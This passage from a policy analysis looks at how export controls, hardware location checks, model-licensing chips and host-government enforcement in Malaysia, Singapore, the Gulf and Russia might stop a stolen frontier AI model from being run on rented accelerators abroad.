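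The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden. The mechanism could involve timing the chip's replies or inspecting it periodically. Companies would also have to tell the department when an exported chip moved, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. Rehman sensibly objects that inspectors should arrive at random, because an operator that knows the date can prepare. Prosecutors allege that people linked to Supermicro prepared for an inspection by filling a site with dummy servers that carried copied serial numbers.

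Huizenga's amendment would also have the department study ways to tell whether someone has "illegally diverted or accessed" a chip. The word "accessed" could cover remote customers. But renting eight chips is usually legal under the November 2026 rule, and a chip that reported only its location and its customer would not show that the model it was running was stolen.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's own staff had told him privately that the company could do it. The H100 prototype makes his account easy to believe, but the staff put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

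### A chip that reports what it runs

The attestation that renters use today covers the chip and its software at startup, but not the model that a customer loads afterward. Engineers could extend it to include the model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a system that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are developing. Hardware keys sign a record of the starting software, and a temporary key then signs the code and data that follow. The companies want to prove how a model was trained, but the same record could include a hash of the weights on an inference server. This system would not stop a customer from using other software that keeps no record.

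An auditor can also test a claim about a model by running the model again. Accelerators round their results, and the rounding errors depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the batch, so a second run often gives slightly different numbers. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that two widely used programs give exactly repeatable results if the auditor knows these conditions and the software avoids certain operations. Cankaya also imitated several kinds of Nvidia chip in software, so the auditor doesn't need the same hardware.

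A renter that declared Kimi K3 and ran a stolen model would fail this test. But a renter that handed over the stolen weights and called them its own product would pass, because those weights produced the answers. The auditor would still have to compare the weights with a fingerprint from the victim.

Physical measurements are even less specific, since detectors such as Kimpson's current probe treat inference as permitted work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that commercial chips have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use, and explores test tasks whose timing shows how busy a chip is. A provider renting to a thief could learn from this that the chips were in use, but not that the model was stolen.

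### A chip that runs only approved models

Two 2024 papers from American research institutes set out much of the case for licensed chips: RAND's "Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms" and "Secure, Governable Chips" from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). RAND's version, offline licensing, would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its license ran out, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Intel already sells something similar for ordinary processors, called Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features already on the chip.

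These licenses cover an amount of computing, which the chip could measure in clock cycles, for example. A thief whose front company had a valid license could spend it on stolen weights. To stop that, the license has to identify the model, as it does in the design in *Resourced Authority* (2026), where each license contains a model's identity, a usage limit and a time window. A full system for accelerators would work roughly like this:

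1. The manufacturer fuses a secret root key and a device number into each chip. It also stores the licensing authority's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and refuses to start an altered version.
3. The customer loads a model, and the firmware computes a hash of the weights.
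4. The customer supplies a license, a small file that contains the model's hash, the chip's device number, a serial number and an expiry date. The authority has signed it with its private key.
5. The firmware checks the signature with the public key and compares the hash and device number with its own. It also rejects any serial number older than the last one it accepted, so the customer can't reuse an old license.
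6. If everything matches, the chip runs at full speed. If not, it stops or slows down.

The license would need to include the device number because the model's developer also needs approval to run it. The model's hash would therefore already be approved, and a chip that checked only the hash would accept a thief's exact copy. A license tied to particular chips would not let a thief run the model on any others.

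At 10 gigabytes a second, hashing the 2-trillion-parameter model assumed earlier would take only a little over three minutes each time the model was loaded. The firmware would then have to prevent the customer's program from replacing the approved weights.

Even RAND's milder penalty would make a large deployment impractical. At 1% of normal speed, the thousand agents that needed about 605 B300s in the earlier estimate would need about 60,000. A single copy might still be of some use to an analyst who could wait 100 times as long for its output.

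### How this differs from encrypting the weights

Developers can already encrypt their weights and release the key only to chips they have approved. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would support such controlled deployment. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) describes a way to tie licensed weights to one device, so that a copy of the file is useless on any other machine. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a system called DistilLock puts a company's model inside protected hardware on a user's own device and lets the user train a smaller model from it without seeing the weights.

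All these methods protect the developer's original file. If a thief gets an unencrypted copy, perhaps from an insider or from a machine where the developer had decrypted the file, encryption no longer helps, because an ordinary accelerator runs any unencrypted file.

Encryption makes theft less likely, while model licenses would make a stolen file less useful. Encryption is much easier to introduce because a developer only has to equip its own machines, whereas licensing would have to cover nearly every suitable chip a thief could rent.

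### Approved lists and banned lists

A licensing authority could allow only models it has approved, or allow every model except those on a banned list. Fine-tuning and rounding change a model's hash, so a thief could get a slightly altered copy past a banned list of hashes. With an approved list of hashes, an honest company that fine-tuned its own model would be locked out until it got a new license.

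An approved list would be a heavy burden on ordinary users. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, many of them small variations on others, and anyone can download and alter an open-weight model. If 100,000 customers each loaded one new or altered model a month, the authority would have to issue 1.2 million licenses a year. It could automate most of that work, but it would need a rule for deciding which models to approve. If it approved every model that didn't resemble a known stolen one, the approved list would work much like a banned list, with the added work of licensing each model.

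An approved list works even less well for training. The model's weights change at every step, so no fixed hash can match them, and the chip would need a separate kind of license for training. A thief could claim to be training the model while using it to produce answers. This claim is hard to disprove because some ordinary training methods also have the model write a lot of text.

An authority could exempt small models from licensing, say those below 100 billion parameters, which would spare most universities and small companies. But a chip usually holds only part of a large model, so its firmware would need information about what the neighboring chips were holding to determine the model's total size. If the assumed model were split across eight B300s, each would hold about 250 gigabytes of it.

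A banned list burdens honest users less but depends on the victim discovering the theft. It would be better for developers to register fingerprints of their closed models in advance. A registered model would run only on devices its developer had named, and everything else would run freely. The table compares the three approaches, assuming that licenses name devices and that chips enforce those licenses.

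| Model a customer loads | Approved list | Banned list | Registered closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a stolen model | Does not run | Runs until somebody reports the theft | Does not run |
| Fine-tuned or rounded copy | Does not run | Runs if the list uses hashes, but probably not if it uses fingerprints | Probably does not run |
| Public open-weight model | Needs a license | Runs | Runs |
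| Company's own new model | Needs a license | Runs | Runs |

Registration would rely on the fingerprint tests described earlier, so the same doubts about very large models apply. A false alarm would do more harm than in customer screening, because it would shut down an honest customer's machine instead of just prompting a phone call. The authority would therefore need to offer quick appeals or let the chip keep running during an investigation.

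### Weights under another name

A chip processes model weights like any other table of numbers, so a program could declare a small approved model and load a stolen one labeled as a database or a collection of measurements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that operators declare which parts of memory hold weights and that trusted software check the claim. It also warns that forbidden weights can leave a cluster disguised as harmless output.

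A chip could run only approved programs that have a fixed place for the weights. That would be fairly secure, but it would stop researchers from writing their own software, a major reason they rent bare machines. Chips could also limit how much unexplained data a program loads. Even a 4-bit copy of the assumed model is 1,000 gigabytes, which is hard to disguise as a minor extra file, though some honest customers load document collections of that size.

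The most developed proposal is Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Inside a sealed enclosure, a small separate processor would sit beside the accelerator or on the path that all its data take. The customer's software would declare each operation and the data it uses, and the small processor would check these declarations by repeating a random sample of the calculations. With about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's power, it could recheck the work of one of that chip's 192 computing blocks. It would also keep a hash of data from outside, so an auditor could later ask where a large file came from.

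Declarations could show that a program keeps multiplying the text by the same terabyte of supposed measurements, which is how a model uses its weights. But someone would have to write a rule that recognizes this pattern in every form. Petrie and Aarne warn that general scanning of undeclared work will produce false alarms and misses, and that an open adversary could keep changing a program until it passed. They suggest that a local AI model could review the logs, and that auditors could recheck old ones as detection improved.

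Physical tampering would probably be a smaller problem with rented chips than with smuggled ones. Petrie and Aarne think a capable state could probably break into the best current enclosures, but it would need physical access to the hardware. A customer renting through a neocloud has only a network connection, so it would have to find a flaw in the software or recruit someone at the data center. An operator working with the thief could provide physical access to the chips.

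### Who signs the licenses?

Whoever holds the signing key decides which models run, so *Resourced Authority* treats custody of the key as a basic question of trust. If the US government held it alone, every government that bought American chips would need American permission to use them. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring signatures from several parties before a chip accepts new rules. If seven governments held keys and a change needed five signatures, any three could block it.

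That would be too slow for 1.2 million licenses a year. The governments would have to agree on the rules and let companies or a technical agency issue individual licenses, which would create new keys to steal. Game consoles, which have long run only software signed by their maker, show the risk. In 2010 hackers worked out the private signing key for Sony's PlayStation 3 because Sony had reused a number that should have been random for each signature.

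License length also involves a tradeoff. *Resourced Authority* describes a design in which a chip never has to contact the authority while the model is answering questions, so a network failure doesn't shut down honest customers. But if a thief obtained a 30-day license by deception and investigators found out on the first day, the chip could keep running the model for another 29 days. Shorter licenses would reduce that period but make every customer more dependent on the authority's servers.

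### What exists and what is only a design

Parts of the system are already in commercial products, but nobody has combined them to make chips refuse an unlicensed large model. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) describes small connected devices that could run a model only if its hash and the hardware's state matched expected values. A server with eight accelerators and changing customers is much harder to control.

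| Stage | Location checks | Reports of what runs | Model licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale or in use | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, Google's tracking of its own chips | Attestation at startup, usage counters on H100s | Intel On Demand, for processor features only |
| Prototype or experiment | Timed replies from H100s | Exact reruns, power and current monitors | None public for large accelerators |
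| Only a design | Automatic shutdown outside permitted countries | flexHEG's small processor checking declared work | Licenses that name a model and a chip, approval by several governments |

Current chips also fall short on security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that run only authorized code and notes that Blackwell still depends on the server's main processor to verify code. The H100's usage counters could help measure computing for a license, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary because Nvidia designed them to find software faults.

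A control built into the chip can take up little space. One design that Ansari describes spreads 10,000 license checkers of up to 40,000 transistors each across an accelerator. Together they would use at most about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Disabling one would achieve little, because each controls a different piece of essential circuitry.

Time is a bigger obstacle than space. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier. If chipmakers had started at the end of 2026, both steps would have been complete between 2030 and 2034. According to Ansari, CNAS estimated in 2024 that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take four more years to spread widely enough.

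Both estimates are probably too optimistic for a stolen model. Old chips stop being useful for frontier development when newer ones do the same work much faster, but 32 H100s will still hold a copy of the assumed model in 2034. The chips are also unlikely to break soon. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a thief with 32 chips would have an 87% chance of going a year without having to replace one.

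*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that engineers can't add these controls to chips that lack suitable firmware. For chips that have it, an update could make them require regular permission to keep running. Operators would have to install the update, and many would refuse unless the US government made it a condition of buying new chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest replacing the network card, which connects a server to others and is easier to swap than the accelerator. That could help monitor large clusters, but a model running on one server sends little except text through its network card.

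### Objections to built-in controls

Nvidia's slogan against such controls is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that its text rules out any reading that would require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That is a good answer for location checks but not for model licenses, because a chip that stops without a valid signature has what most people would call a kill switch. To require such chips, Congress would have to pass a different law and drop this bill's promise.

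*Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, by Nellis and Martina, reports that China's main cybersecurity regulator called Nvidia in for questioning about whether its chips contained backdoors, which the company strongly denied. Software experts told Nellis and Martina that Nvidia could add location checks without weakening its chips' security. Beijing has an obvious interest in opposing American controls on Chinese buyers, but its worry about licensing is reasonable. A government that could deny a license to a stolen model could also deny one to a Chinese hospital's lawful model during a trade dispute.

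The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a more technical objection, that location features would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The risk seems fairly small for a chip that only signs a random number and sends it back. It would be much greater with licensing, because an attacker who found a flaw or stole the signing keys might be able to stop thousands of machines at once. The US government tried something similar in 1993, when it promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but kept a way for investigators to listen in. A researcher found a way around that feature the next year, and the plan failed.

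Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also questioned the need for location checks, saying in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling H100s.

Buyers would also have a commercial reason to avoid licensed chips. A Malaysian operator would probably prefer an accelerator that doesn't need regular permission from abroad, even if it were somewhat slower. CNAS (2024) suggested offsetting this by exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. An operator might accept a license check if it meant getting its servers months earlier, and chipmakers would then have a reason to build in such a check.

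## Will host governments enforce the rules?

Host governments will probably act on a large, embarrassing case once Washington brings it to them, but few can find a small rental on their own. The November 2026 rule binds a foreign data center because its operator has American chips and wants more. American officers can't search a building or arrest anyone in Malaysia, so they depend on the host's police, customs service and courts, which apply local law.

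| Host | What its government can act on | What it risks by refusing to help |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Chips that leave the country without a permit | A large data center industry |
| Singapore | Lies told to a seller | Its reputation as a clean place to trade |
| Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Breaches of the conditions on their chip licenses | Future shipments for huge projects |
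| Russia | Nothing it would want to use | Very little, since it is already under embargo |

### How many inspectors?

BIS had about a dozen export-control officers abroad in 2025. According to the Center for a New American Security, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia and handled every kind of controlled goods, not just AI chips. BIS may have added staff since then, and it can send agents from the United States for a big case.

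Malaysia has 117 approved data center projects, some still under construction, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Thailand had 42 data centers in February, according to Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026). If one officer spent two working days at each of these 159 sites, one round of visits would take 318 working days, well over a year. This total excludes Singapore, Indonesia and Australia. Many of the sites may have no advanced accelerators, but the officer would first have to find out which ones do.

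### Malaysia

Malaysia's main law on AI chips deals with smuggling. Since July 2025, anyone sending high-performance American AI chips out of the country has needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. According to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, importing the chips requires no license, and data centers don't have to tell the government who their end users are. The permit rule doesn't apply to a foreign customer who logs in to a server in Johor, because no chip leaves Malaysia.

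On 10 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, was not under investigation because Malaysia had no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Two days later, he said that if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

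Johari's ministry then said that it had not cleared Speedmatrix and was checking with customs whether any imported chips had left the country. By 18 November, two days after Washington announced the new rule, Malaysia was investigating the company. But in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Johari said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and would need the shipping manifests, because "We cannot simply accuse." *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that the government began preparing an advisory for data center operators after Washington blacklisted Speedmatrix. No charges had followed by late November.

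The timing suggests that American pressure works, although the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive was also drawing press attention to the company. The pressure works partly because so much money is at stake. Data centers accounted for 43.9% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, and bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new projects had stalled. But people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, so a government that drove out every Chinese customer would itself cause much of the economic damage it was trying to avoid.

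Malaysia is considering a law that would let it monitor data centers. Anyone applying to build one would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of accelerators they plan to bring in. This would give inspectors a much better list of sites. As the minister described it, though, the law would not record who rents the machines, so a customer with eight chips would not appear.

### Singapore

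In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors used the country's fraud law to charge three men with deceiving suppliers about where servers would end up. Singapore's home affairs minister said the servers, which came from Dell and Supermicro and went on to Malaysia, were worth about $390 million. The court repeatedly adjourned the case that year while police kept investigating. The government said at the time that it had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls but would not tolerate companies using deception to get around them.

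Fraud law could be more useful against a thief than Malaysia's permit rule, because it can apply even when no chips move. A front company that lied to a Singaporean data center about who was paying for its servers might be committing fraud even if it rented only eight chips. But prosecutors have to prove that somebody made a false statement and that it deceived the other side, and nobody makes a false statement in the chain of honest contracts described earlier.

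The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to prove wrongdoing. Singaporean police investigated suspected false declarations in server purchases and joined American agents in inspecting the company in June 2025. They found too little evidence to charge Alice Huang, its former chief executive. But they warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and Singapore barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations of the company and six other people continue.

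Singapore partly blames the United States. Its home affairs ministry complained on 12 November that American authorities had given it little information or help, and ministers raised the matter in Washington that week (Garekar 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). American prosecutors often keep evidence to themselves during a criminal case, and they may not have been free to share it if the suspicion came from intelligence. The problem would be worse with stolen weights, since the US government might have learned of the theft from a source it could not reveal.

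Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that Singapore was looking at whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). That is a narrower question than whether it broke American laws. But Singapore is working with the United States on a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia chip investigations* (2026). This goes beyond its position in early 2025. If the mechanism includes sharing evidence, it would deal with the ministry's main complaint.

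### The Gulf's conditions

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates agreed to American conditions before most of their chips arrived. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. They said its computing power would be reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, with strict identity checks on customers. That November the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, if they met security and reporting requirements. Humain's chief executive said the company would not buy Huawei equipment.

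On paper, these are the strongest terms any of the hosts has accepted on remote users. They limit who may run the cloud service as well as who may own the chips. They are also easier to enforce, because both countries want far more chips than they have and each new shipment needs an American license. Washington can stop the next shipment without winning a case in a local court.

The announcements gave few details, so it is unclear whether an operator has to report a customer who rents a single server. One copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model assumed earlier needs eight of Humain's 35,000 chips, or about 0.02%. An approved provider could follow every condition and still accept a convincing front company as a customer. American officials also used to worry about G42's own links with Chinese companies, including Huawei, and the conditions rely heavily on G42 having actually cut those links.

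### Countries with no wish to help

A government aligned with the thief might refuse every American request. Russia is the best-documented example, and it has restricted hardware. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight accelerators, usually H100s or similar chips. If all of them were full, the shipments contained 8,888 chips, enough to run about 277 copies of the assumed model at four servers each.

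Russia also has older chips that it bought legally. The internet company Yandex announced a supercomputer with 1,592 of Nvidia's A100s in 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine brought much tighter controls. The larger version of the A100 has as much memory as an H100, so these chips could hold another 49 copies, though the copies would run slowly. There is much less public evidence about Iran, North Korea and Belarus.

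Russian machines would therefore be enough for a team of analysts and probably for a few hundred agents. They would be safe from American warrants and from most American threats, since the United States already refuses to supply Russia and has little left to withhold. Russia's own agencies would just be running the model at home. China would be handing a leading American model to the Russian intelligence services, which could copy it, in return for the use of a few thousand chips, when it already has far more of its own.

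### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

None of the five countries that now need a license for advanced chips has said it will defy the rule. Malaysia told its data centers to comply and asked Washington to explain how the rule treats services to third parties. Johari said the rule would give investors "clear direction".

Thai officials have mostly tried to calm investors. The commerce ministry stressed that the rule is not a ban and that the United States supplies only 0.7% of Thailand's chip imports, according to Bangkokbiznews' *“ศุภจี” เร่งประเมินผลกระทบสหรัฐฯ คุมส่งออกชิป AI* (2026). That figure is not very reassuring, because the rule also covers Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The central bank expects limited effects if Thai businesses can explain their investments to the Americans. An industry source in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) predicted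 delays and higher costs. Operators would have to establish who owns each customer, who ultimately uses the chips and whether the customer passes its access to anyone else. These are the right questions for finding a hidden thief, but operators would ask them to protect their own chip supply and may accept the first plausible answer.

Indonesia's digital minister said on 27 November that the government had prepared three measures in response to US AI chip export controls (Antara News, *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls*, 2026). Four days later, *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (Antara News, 2026) reported that the US was ready to cooperate with Indonesia on secure exports. If this leads to an agreement like the Gulf ones, Indonesia could get its chips in exchange for checks on who uses them.

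Brazil's government does not appear to have responded in the first days. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the rule doesn't explain why Brazil is on the list, and suggests that the reason is the data center project at the port of Pecém, in Ceará, where ByteDance is building its campus.

China objected much more strongly. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said that China would take countermeasures if the United States were to "insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither ministry specified a countermeasure. The threat came days before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald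 Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so it may have been partly a bargaining position.

China has real options, though. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and then suspended them as part of a deal with Trump. It can also press the host countries' companies directly. When BIS warned the world against using Huawei's Ascend chips in May 2025, China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the American measures might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. If Beijing took the same position on remote access, the United States could punish a Malaysian operator with business in China for keeping a Chinese tenant, and China could punish it for evicting that tenant.

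### What Washington threatens

The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the rule that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It lists possible penalties for them, including restrictions on their exports to the United States, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export-control system. It could also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

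Malaysia would fear import restrictions because it sells a great deal of electronics to the United States. The restrictions would also hurt American companies, since Malaysia tests and packages roughly 13% of the world's chips, including some for Intel. Washington is therefore more likely to start with individual companies, as it did with Megaspeed.

The threat of penalties is also poorly suited to stolen models. A government can fairly be accused of tolerating evasion if thousands of restricted chips disappear from its ports, or if it ignores a detailed request for help. But it can't tolerate something it doesn't know about, and nobody would expect Thai police to discover a stolen model running on eight rented chips. The penalties should make host governments respond quickly to a tip, but they do little to make a tip more likely.

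### Does pressure just move the trade?

Critics of tighter enforcement argue that pressure on cooperative countries sends the business to less cooperative ones, where American investigators will see even less. The Russian servers give this some support. Dell and Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia, so the servers went through India, apparently after arriving there from Malaysia. Bloomberg found that India had become Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology.

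The usual reply is that a data center is much harder to move than a shipment. Uncooperative countries tend to have few advanced chips, unreliable power and no access to the manufacturer's spare parts. This is a good answer for large deployments. At two kilowatts per chip, a national public service with 12,000 B300s needs 24 megawatts around the clock, plus cooling, technicians and fast connections. Building that in a country under American suspicion would take years and a steady supply of smuggled hardware.

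Electricity supply does little to limit where small deployments can run. The 608 chips in the upper estimate for a thousand agents draw about 1.2 megawatts, which a modest factory might use, and a single copy on eight B300s draws 16 kilowatts. Almost any country can supply that, and a diesel generator could do so if the grid failed.

A thief gains very little by moving a small deployment to a country with hardly any accelerators, because there are few to rent and too few honest customers to hide among. The thief would have to smuggle in a server, and if it can do that, it can smuggle the server home instead, where foreign police will not see it.

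A thief who leaves Southeast Asia might do better in a country that cooperates closely with Washington. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had secured access to a large share of the roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips that a Japanese company, Datasection, was installing near Osaka. A lease that large now needs a license, but Japan is not one of the five countries, and a renter who wants eight chips stays far below the limit. Japanese police would probably respond faster to an American request than Malaysian police would, but somebody would still need to tell them which customer to investigate.
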